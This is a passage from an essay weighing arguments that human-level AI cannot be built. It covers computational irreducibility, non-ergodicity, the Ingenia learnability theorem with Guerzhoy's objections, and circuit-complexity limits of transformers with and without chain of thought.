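Wolfram (2023) does see a limit to what a network can learn. In an essay on how ChatGPT works, he described a trade-off between a system's ability to compute and the ease of training it. Training changes the weights a little at a time, which helps only if small changes have fairly regular effects. The more irreducible computation a system performs, the fewer regularities training can exploit. He regarded ChatGPT as an extreme case of this trade-off, because the network that produces each token had no loops. He concluded that a neural network could not work out the results of mathematical or computational science unless it used ordinary software as a tool.

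Yet he wrote that a big enough network might be able to do whatever people can readily do. People are also bad at irreducible computation, and hardly anyone can run a non-trivial program in their head. When ChatGPT wrote passable essays, he concluded that writing them requires less computation than people had assumed.

Much depends on the word "readily". A skeptic can fairly say that general intelligence includes slow work, such as proving a theorem or designing an engine, which can take a person years, with notebooks, instruments and colleagues. But then the person should be compared with a model that is also given more time. Wolfram's trade-off applies most clearly to a single pass. A model with a chain of thought can perform many steps in sequence, and one with a scaffold can run a program when a problem requires exact computation. Bitonti allows that an LLM in the right configuration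 might escape the argument for this reason, but adds that none had done so at the time of writing.

In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) called AI "unquestionably useful" in mathematics, above all because it can connect results scattered across millions of papers. He now emphasizes a different human contribution, the imagination to choose which questions are worth asking. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which Not Boring reported, is compatible with that view, since people had posed the question long before. The proof is much harder to reconcile with Bitonti's claim that networks cannot get beyond their data. Whether or not Wolfram is right about choosing questions, his point does not follow from irreducibility.

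### Weather, proteins and other expensive processes

Wolfram used a cellular automaton to test whether a neural network can learn to predict a process from its results when the process takes a lot of computation to simulate and has no known formula. He trained a network of 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, and had it continue a pattern from its upper half. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple. Elsewhere it was often "vaguely right" but missed the details, and each error made the following rows worse. This is how a learned shortcut should fail if the automaton is irreducible, although a larger network might have done better.

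Protein folding turned out more favourably. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and calculating that shape from basic physics was never practical. Neural networks now predict it from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, does this well enough that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It predicts the folded structure without reproducing the movements by which a real chain folds.

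Wolfram's explanation in 2024 was that predicting how a protein folds is easier than calculating the full physics, because people want only the general shape and recognisable parts such as helices, not the exact position of every atom. He suspected that a network mostly matches stretches of the chain to proteins it has seen and finds a plausible way to join them, helped somewhat by regularities nobody had noticed. In the examples he examined, predictions agreed well with experiment for proteins with simple structures and often less well for complicated ones. He doubted that networks would cope with surprises among random sequences, which are unlike most sequences found in biology.

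He expected the same of weather. A network could learn typical patterns and combine them, but if there was no shortcut to answering a question such as whether it will rain tomorrow, only explicit computation would answer it. Learned forecasting was already better than this suggests. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the European weather centre's main physics-based model on about 90% of the measures tested and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

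GraphCast forecasts the weather ten days ahead in forty steps. Each step predicts the weather six hours later, and that prediction becomes the starting point for the next step. GraphCast therefore still runs a process, but with much longer steps than the physical simulation. An LLM that reasons to an answer one token at a time is more like GraphCast than like a formula that gives the answer at once.

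There are two good reasons not to be reassured by these cases. First, nobody has proved that folding or weather is irreducible, so the cases cannot show that irreducible processes have useful shortcuts. Second, both networks learned from very large collections of examples in which similar cases recur. Related proteins have related shapes, and most weather resembles some earlier weather, but general intelligence is supposed to work in situations without close precedents. A skeptic can therefore expect an LLM to imitate ordinary thinking well but original thinking badly.

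The first objection applies equally to the brain. People call the brain irreducible because it is complicated, would take a lot of computation to simulate, and has no known formula. All of this was true of protein folding, where it turned out to be a bad reason to expect a learned model to fail. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) considers whether irreducible physics would prevent people from building new smart machines. It argues that the physical world is remarkably stable, so one can often remember how things behave instead of repeating the whole computation. The theory of irreducibility does not determine how far a model can go beyond remembered cases, so this has to be tested on unfamiliar tasks.

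### Predicting a mind and building one

The most serious fault in the argument is the step from "no shortcut" to "cannot reproduce". Irreducibility means there is no shortcut to the outcome of a particular process from a particular start, but it does not prevent anyone from building another process of the same kind. A programmer can write rule 30 in one line, although nobody knows how to find its millionth centre cell without a great deal of computation. Wolfram's Mathematica used rule 30 for years to generate random numbers. A generator that produced completely different digits could have replaced it, because users only needed the numbers to be random.

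In the same way, an AGI has to solve the kinds of problems that a capable person can solve, but it does not have to write the exact sentence that a particular novelist would have written. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses theories on which people's decisions seem free because predicting them would take enormous effort. Even if such a theory is correct, it is still possible to make more beings whose decisions are equally hard to predict, as parents do without being able to forecast what their children will think.

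In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) argues that genuinely replicating human cognition is computationally intractable, by which Lin means building systems that behave like humans under all circumstances. If that means matching a particular person, no human could do it either, so the standard doesn't distinguish machines from humans. If it means responding as some person might, the requirement is much looser, and Lin gives no reason to think it is intractable. *10 quick takes about AGI* also points out that a particular instance of an NP-hard problem may have a regularity that makes it easy.

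A better defence of the step is that nobody has the rule for a mind, so developers have to work from its outputs, whereas rule 30 is easy to copy because Wolfram published it. A billion cells from the centre column alone would look like coin tosses and give a researcher little hint of the eight-entry table that produced them. It might be equally hard to infer from an irreducible mind's outputs how it works.

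Human text, however, is much more predictable than that column. A model that finds no pattern in a series of coin tosses cannot reduce its average error below 1 bit per toss. On text, a model guessing blindly among 50,000 tokens would average about 15.6 bits per token, while trained models average a few bits. Human writing therefore contains many regularities that a network can find, whatever goes on in the brains that produce it. It also includes worked solutions, arguments and corrections, which record some of the steps as well as the results.

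The skeptic can still point to the few bits that remain. Ordinary words dominate an average over billions of tokens, and the rare token at which a writer has a new idea hardly affects it. A model could therefore predict text very well and still miss what matters most, and pre-training alone may not prevent this. But reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than agreement with existing text, so the model can learn a step that no one wrote down. The objection then becomes one about what a network can learn from feasible amounts of data and practice, and Guerzhoy bases much of the skeptical case on that question.

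### Simulating a brain or rerunning evolution

Both routes that the argument leaves open may well be distant. Estimates of the computation they would take are very large and vary enormously. But they are the only routes if AGI has to repeat the process behind human intelligence, and the difference between predicting and building removes the reason to think it has to.

The history of AI also counts against it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, assumed that researchers would describe features of thought precisely and then put them into machines. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the journalist Robert Wright observes that language models were developed without that understanding of thought. He thinks training a model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. The likeness is loose, but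 it suggests that people could get some of what evolution achieved without repeating the history of life, by searching a vast number of configurations for ones that work, with a goal people have chosen and much faster feedback than survival provides.

Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. If humans are physical systems, then evolution, a physical process, has already produced beings with that ability. If the problem were intractable, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He considers it more sensible to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe that such an unlikely event occurred.

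Guerzhoy himself mentions a possible reply, which is that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, so its success is decent evidence that physics does not put intelligence out of reach, but poor evidence that building it will be quick. For AGI to be far off, every alternative to LLMs would also have to take a long time, and irreducibility gives no reason to expect that.

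### Where irreducibility does set limits

Computational irreducibility is a stronger objection to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine could foresee everything. According to a passage quoted in *The limited upside of interpretability*, ecological systems often have no shortcut like the one for predicting eclipses, so a simplified model cannot skip their intermediate steps. Wolfram expects the same of much of nature and firmly denies that AI can solve all of science. He also denies that human scientists can, as his Principle of Computational Equivalence implies.

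Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws a stronger conclusion. He has said that "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, understands him to mean that this difficulty will prevent AI from becoming a superhuman engineer. Shapira prefers to think of intelligence as the ability to hit small, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities. Engineers do this without simulating the universe. They choose designs whose behaviour they can predict, leave a margin for error and test prototypes. An AI engineer would have to do the same, and might sometimes have to wait for an experiment to finish. That could slow down a superintelligence considerably, but it would not prevent AI from matching human engineers, who work under the same restriction.

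The behaviour of a mind, human or artificial, may be just as hard to predict. If a model's reasoning is irreducible, its developers have no general way to know what it will conclude except to run it. They can still find regularities in its behaviour, as people do with their friends.

The development of AI is another process of this sort. Wolfram (2023) warned in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that any attempt to predict how it will unfold runs into computational irreducibility. If he is right, the argument's last step has a separate problem, because irreducibility undermines a confident forecast that AGI is far off as much as a confident forecast that it is near.

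## Two attempted proofs that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to run a process whose rule is already known. Other skeptics argue that developers can never find the rule for human intelligence, or anything close enough to it. A process can have either difficulty without the other. Anyone who sees a few complete rows of rule 30 can work out the rule, although there is no known shortcut for computing later rows. With a good cipher, a laptop that has the secret key can encrypt a message in an instant, but someone who has only old messages and their encrypted versions has no feasible way to work out how to encrypt the next one. Thinking could likewise take little computation and still be very hard to learn from examples.

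Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate model of a mind. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that a suitable program exists, but argue that learning it from data would take an astronomical amount of time. Both groups present their conclusions as mathematical results.

### Complex systems and the gamble

Landgrebe and Smith made their case in a 2022 book, which they revised in 2025. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the case and answers objections. They start from the fact that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They argue that without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce the system's behaviour.

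They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured in explicit equations. In a complex system, the parts interact, several forces act at once, and energy keeps flowing through, so the system never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on context, and even the set of states it can be in keeps changing. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex, including the brain and its surroundings. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and they think partial models of a brain are not enough, because intelligence requires the whole system to work.

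The formal part of their case is about non-ergodicity. Suppose a quantity X changes at random over time. One can average it along a single history, or average it over all the histories that might have happened. In an ergodic process the two agree in the long run:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

The left side is the average over one history up to time T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. In a non-ergodic process, the left side either never settles or settles at a value other than E[X].

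Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a gambler flips a fair coin, which multiplies their wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many tails as heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with $100 each have about $13,150 on average, while the median gambler has 52 cents. Only about 14% are ahead, and the very large gains of a few account for the high average.

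An average over many histories can therefore be badly misleading about any one of them, but that doesn't make the process hard to model. A program given a few hundred rounds of one gambler's results would find the two factors and roughly how often each occurs. It could then state the odds for later rounds about as well as anyone. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. The argument therefore rests on that claim about real systems, which the gamble does little to support. Human writing, at least, has many such patterns, as its predictability shows.

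### From shifting data to an impossible model

Non-ergodicity matters for machine learning, on their account, because of what training assumes. A learning program looks for a function f with a small average loss on n examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the output f(xᵢ) is when the right answer is yᵢ. Developers care about the expected loss on future cases. The average loss on past examples estimates this well if past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings never produce a fixed distribution, because a system in use always receives cases from outside its training distribution. If so, a low training error does not guarantee good performance later. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces.

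They are right that the guarantee disappears when the two distributions differ, but a difference alone does not imply failure. If the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss can rise by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. If that difference is 0.02, an error rate of 3% can rise to 5% at most. To prove failure, they would have to show that the distributions differ by a large amount.

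Even a large shift can be harmless if the rule that connects question and answer stays the same. A child who learned to add with numbers below a thousand can also add numbers in the millions. A shift is damaging when it changes the rule, as when a word acquires a new meaning or a parliament changes the law. A model with fixed weights will then be wrong until someone gives it the new information.

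Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh, held-out data will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, so nearly every paragraph a model reads or writes is new. They presumably mean new kinds of problem, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 answered questions that nobody had answered before. Their argument that leaked test questions inflate some benchmark scores is stronger, though they acknowledge that this doesn't make AGI impossible.

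### What networks can represent and what physics allows

Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorems of 1989. A network with one hidden layer of artificial neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy, if it has enough neurons and their response curve is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it.

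Landgrebe and Smith reply that suitable weights may exist even if no training procedure finds them. They are right, which is why the theorems are poor evidence that AGI is coming. They also object that nature isn't confined to a fixed, bounded region and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The stability objection is less convincing. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but the input can include whatever happened in between. A language model's reply also depends on the whole conversation so far.

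A more ambitious objection comes from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, an idea now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He meant a quantum computer, since ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in his strict sense. If the principle holds and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can simulate a brain.

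Landgrebe and Smith point out that the principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody can obtain what a simulation would need, which is the equations and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only one history of a non-ergodic system and so could not forecast an open world. But a person's mental life is also one history of one brain, and people can't forecast an open world either, so a machine that went through that history would be as intelligent as the person.

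Landgrebe and Smith also weaken their thesis with these answers. They are strict materialists, and they deny claiming that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. They claim that nobody can obtain a model of those dynamics. Yet they also make the much stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible and that no machine will ever achieve it.

### Whether AGI needs a copy of the brain

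In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, found the same shift in the book's argument. He separates two senses of "cannot". In the epistemic sense, nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. In the logical sense, no such method could exist. Turing established a logical "cannot" for the halting problem by deriving a contradiction. Rapaport reads Landgrebe and Smith as asserting the logical sense but supporting it with the epistemic one, largely by going through existing methods and finding each inadequate. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever get the mathematics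 they needed.

His more important reply is to the book's premise that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport uses "emulate" for producing a behaviour by the same procedure and "simulate" for producing it by any procedure. For example, two programs can alphabetize the same list of names by different methods. AGI requires only simulation, and not of any particular person, since human abilities vary widely and a machine need only fall somewhere within that range. He compares the book's argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough.

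Landgrebe and Smith can answer that an approximate model is useless even for this purpose. Rapaport thinks they come closest to a proof when they claim that the results of an approximation deviate exponentially from reality. That can happen when a forecast of a chaotic system runs for a long time without correction, but an agent gets corrections constantly. A driver doesn't plan every movement of the steering wheel before setting off, and weather centres restart their forecasts from new measurements. The atmosphere is a complex system by Landgrebe and Smith's definition, yet GraphCast's ten-day forecasts are useful. They would call any such model partial. Rapaport agrees that all models are partial, but so are the ones people act on. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has.

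Rapaport was defending the possibility of AGI on computers in general and had no particular faith in LLMs. He thought in 2023 that statistical learning alone would probably not be enough, and that ChatGPT only looked as if it could reason and plan. One can therefore accept all his objections to the book and still believe that LLMs are the wrong route to AGI.

### Why brains would escape the argument

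Brains also learn from a finite sample of a changing world, and no theorem guarantees that what worked yesterday will work tomorrow. If these facts made adequate behaviour impossible, people could not behave adequately. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They do not explain in the paper how the brain does this. The claim that it needs no preparation is hard to accept, because a child has a long evolutionary history behind it and still needs years of practice before it can safely cross a road alone.

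Landgrebe and Smith could consistently say that a brain does not need a mathematical model, because it is a complex system reacting directly to other complex systems. But then the finite sample and the shifting distribution would no longer explain why machines fail and brains succeed. The argument would depend entirely on the premise that a machine can do only what an adequate model of the brain lets it do. Training requires no such model, which is why developers could build language models without first understanding how people think. Landgrebe and Smith regard the network itself as a huge implicit model, but it only has to be adequate for producing intelligent behaviour, which is what Rapaport said AGI requires.

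Landgrebe and Smith also argue that much practical skill is unconscious and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. People can't write down how they balance or catch a ball, but a robot can record its own movements and their results, so the lack of written descriptions does not make the data unobtainable.

The only part of their case that holds up is the complaint that an LLM's weights stay fixed during use while the world changes. We have to learn from experiments, not from the theory of ergodicity, how hard it is to build a machine that keeps up with those changes by itself.

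### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concede far more to the other side in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation and even allow that it may be fast, so their theorem would apply even to a mind with no irreducible steps. In their argument, the difficulty lies entirely in finding the program.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with a behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the smaller set that a human might show in situation s. They call the engineer's problem AI-by-Learning:

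- **Given:** a size limit K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D.
- **Task:** find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be small but not negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance, and the learning method may fail in most of its attempts to produce such a program. For example, if 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds about 1.56% of the time. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n², the program has to succeed about 1.57% of the time.

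To prove that even this is too hard, they use a problem that has nothing to do with people, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x has n binary digits and y is a single digit, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k always gets y right from x.
- **Chance:** no program that short gets y right with probability above ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The amount added to ½ shrinks extremely fast as n grows.

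The problem is to decide which case it is. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, even though the cases are very different. A perfect program can be as hard to find as the key to a cipher, and for k = 300 there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of that length to try.

Now suppose that somebody had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues turn it into a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

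1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours, so the chance level is ½.
2. Run M on the samples many times. A single run may have only a small probability of success, but if that probability is 1%, then 500 runs give a better than 99% chance of at least one success.
3. Test each program that M produces on fresh samples, and keep the best.
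4. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats ½, and "chance" if it doesn't.

M finds a program that beats chance in the perfect case, because a good one exists, but not in the chance case, because none exists. If M is fast, the whole procedure takes polynomial time, which would make it a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, and if they are right, no fast M exists either.

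Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it such as language or reasoning. They call these AI systems "decoys". They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately, because a fast way of making and joining the parts would be a fast way of making the whole. If a system seems very human-like, they think nobody has tested it critically enough.

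### Hard in the worst case, or hard in this case

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the way the proof uses M. Dr. Ingenia wanted a method that learns human behaviour, but the proof gives M samples from whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance involves. M could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those samples, in which case no contradiction follows.

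The paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring M to succeed "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work on that reading. But the theorem then concerns a method that can learn every pattern a fast process can generate. AI developers do not need such a method, and theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot feasibly be learned from examples.

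He shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. Every step remains the same, so the proof would imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would also cover the plainly easy task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by whether their average intensity is below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

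A problem that is hard in its worst cases can still be easy in the case at hand. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". SAT is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method when every condition has only two variables. The method sets one variable and follows the consequences until they stop or contradict each other. Given "A or B", for example, making A false forces B to be true, which may force the value of another variable.

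Human behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit such structure through an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. The 2012 network, for example, was convolutional. It applied the same small filters across the whole picture, so it did not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part. A proof that human behaviour cannot be learned would need an exact definition of "human-like" and an argument that no usable bias suits it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned. It remains possible that nobody will ever find the right bias, but the Ingenia theorem gives no evidence of that.

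The proof would have another weakness even if someone repaired the distribution. NP-hardness doesn't give the number of steps for any particular n, and the situations people deal with are limited in size, so the theorem cannot show that human-level performance is beyond actual computers. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that the systems built so far fail even the theorem's low standard of beating chance. This is very hard to believe, because a chatbot's reply to a question is usually sensible, while a random string of letters almost never is.

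### Van Rooij's defence and the 2026 restatement

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij defends the proof by saying that it covers only distributions that a polynomial-time process can sample from, not completely arbitrary ones. Human behaviour presumably meets that condition. But the restriction is too weak, because it still admits distributions full of strings that no person would write, and others in which the answers come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can feasibly reverse.

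A more promising repair would be to find something unlearnable within human behaviour itself. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so perhaps some of what people write is as unpredictable as a cipher. Guerzhoy points out that learning may become much easier if the training data include the person's working, and that the task may become artificial if the working is removed. If a person encrypts messages with a secret pad of random digits, neither a model nor other people could learn to predict them. *10 quick takes about AGI* has a similar example, a text that gives a hash and then the input that produced it, where a model that cannot fill in the input is no worse than a human reader.

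*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) treats the result as established. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and they do not address the objection about distributions. They mainly warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or theories, and against using them in place of human participants. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they say that research based on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute" for understanding and replicating human thought.

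Much of the warning is sensible even without the theorem. One of their examples is a tide table, which predicts the tides without explaining them. Similarly, a network could predict people's answers in an experiment without helping psychologists understand how people think. An engineer who wants a machine to prove theorems or diagnose diseases does not need that understanding. The engineer can also use information that AI-by-Learning leaves out, since Dr. Ingenia's samples show only what people do, whereas reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers.

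## Theory of what a language model can compute

A network can only carry out computations that its design allows, whatever data and rewards developers use to train it. Theorists have worked out much of what a transformer can compute. This depends mainly on whether it has to respond at once or can write out intermediate steps first.

### Why a single pass is shallow

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, attention mixes information from other positions into every position, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. Each layer needs the output of the one before it, so a network with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work in sequence, whether its input has ten tokens or a million. A longer input only increases the work in each round.

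Theorists compare such networks with circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of gates, each of which turns some bits into one new bit. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of one length only, so a problem with inputs of every length n needs a family of circuits, one for each n. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if some family solves it under these conditions:

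- The depth stays below a fixed limit however large n gets.
- The number of gates grows only polynomially with n.
- The gates are NOT, AND, OR and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, a gate can have any number of inputs.
- One simple procedure can generate all the circuits.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, enough to record a position in an input of length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. A constant-depth circuit can do the arithmetic of one layer, using majority gates for the averages that attention takes over many positions. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives constant depth. *Transformers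 in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to far more precise numbers than any practical network uses.

TC⁰ includes addition, multiplication, sorting and predicting the cells of rule 90. To predict a cell t rows below any first row, a circuit can compare binary digits to find the first-row cells that affect it, then check whether an odd number of them are black. Both operations take constant depth, so a single pass could in principle predict row 1,000 of rule 90 with no more layers than it would need for row 10.

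### Rule 110 in a single pass

Rule 110 has no known formula of this kind. Cook (2009) explains in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* that a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, the next five rows are 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

A network could use one layer for each row, so a network with 100 layers would get no further than row 100. It could also jump k rows at once by looking up the answer in a table. The cell k rows down depends on 2k + 1 cells, so the table needs 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries, which is 8 for one row, about 2 million for ten and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for fifty.

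There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer method exists. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) report their proof that predicting t steps of rule 110 is P-complete. The input must include t written as t marks, so it is at least as long as the number of rows. Cook had already proved that rule 110 can run any program, but his construction was exponentially slow. Proving P-completeness requires a fast construction, which Neary and Woods found.

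If a single pass could predict rule 110 correctly in every case, anyone could solve any problem in P by translating it into a first row and running the network once. If the translation were in TC⁰, then TC⁰ would equal P. The usual definition of P-completeness allows slightly more powerful translations, which use memory proportional to log n. With those translations, every problem in P would be solvable with that little memory. Most theorists expect both conclusions to be false, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question in August 2026.

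A single pass through the network almost certainly cannot solve every instance of a P-complete problem. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this limit applies only to large enough inputs and to exact solutions, so a network may still predict short runs of rule 110 perfectly or be right for most starting rows. People have a similar limit when they must answer at a glance. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a judgement made in half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence.

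P-completeness is also weaker than irreducibility, which concerns the total amount of computation. Neary and Woods's result makes it unlikely that a huge number of processors working in parallel could predict rule 110 in very few rounds. It does not exclude a sequential method that takes much less computation than running the rule.

### Rule 110 with a chain of thought

A model that can write out intermediate steps doesn't need a shortcut. A cell in row t depends on 2t − 1 cells in row 1, 2t − 3 in row 2, and so on down to itself, for a total of t² cells. The model can write these out one token at a time, and for each token it only has to find three earlier ones and apply a table with eight entries, which takes a few layers. A cell in row 5 takes 25 tokens, one in row 100 takes 10,000, and one in row 1,000 takes a million. An agent that can run code would write a short program and get the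 cell in row 1,000 almost immediately.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that the same approach works for any Turing machine. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Although the model has no tape, it can work out what is on the tape from this log:

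1. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's current position.
2. It finds the last time the machine was at that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The symbol and the current state determine the next token. The power of a transformer therefore depends on how the length of its chain grows with the length n of the input:

| Length of the chain | What the network can solve |
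|---|---|
| No intermediate tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Little or nothing more |
| About n tokens | Everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that takes much more than n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row includes rule 110 and every other P-complete problem. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered way of rescaling the numbers between layers. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work showed that a transformer with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if its chain can be as long as needed.

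*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proved that longer chains always add power. For any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)¹⁺ᵋ solve problems that chains of length r(n) cannot. Because chains and Turing machines can simulate each other fairly efficiently, the time hierarchy theorem implies a cruder result, that chains of length r(n)⁹ can do more than chains of length r(n).

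Le and colleagues refined this result with a proof by contradiction. They supposed that going from r to r¹⁺ᵋ added nothing, then padded the inputs with filler symbols. The same number of steps is a smaller function of a longer input's length, so going from r¹⁺ᵋ to r¹⁺²ᵋ would also add nothing. Repeating the argument eventually reaches r⁹, which contradicts the crude result. No fixed token budget is therefore enough for every problem, just as no fixed running time is enough for an ordinary computer.

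### Serial scaling

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems require more sequential steps, which extra parallel computation cannot replace. For example, many easy Sudoku puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others. They expect physical simulation, planning and mathematical question answering to resemble the hard puzzle.

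Some of their evidence comes from 2025 tests on four sets of mathematics problems. With the same total number of tokens, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones. They also proved that a diffusion model, which improves a noisy answer over many rounds, stays within TC⁰ if its underlying network does and the answer has a fixed size. So the number of rounds alone doesn't determine how much sequential computation a system can do.

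Liu and colleagues overstate the case when they say that rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, because P-completeness doesn't imply that. They acknowledge that a problem may be serial only in its worst cases, and that an approximate parallel solution may be good enough. Their hypothesis supports reasoning models more than it supports the skeptics, because they list chain of thought among the methods that can solve serial problems.

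In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal suggested a broader difficulty, which they called the parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the networks process it in parallel, but this parallelism also limits how many sequential steps a network can perform in a single pass. Chain of thought partly avoids the tradeoff, because the network can learn from all the steps of a worked solution in the training text in parallel, and only has to go through steps in order when it writes a new solution.

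### What a network can express and what training finds

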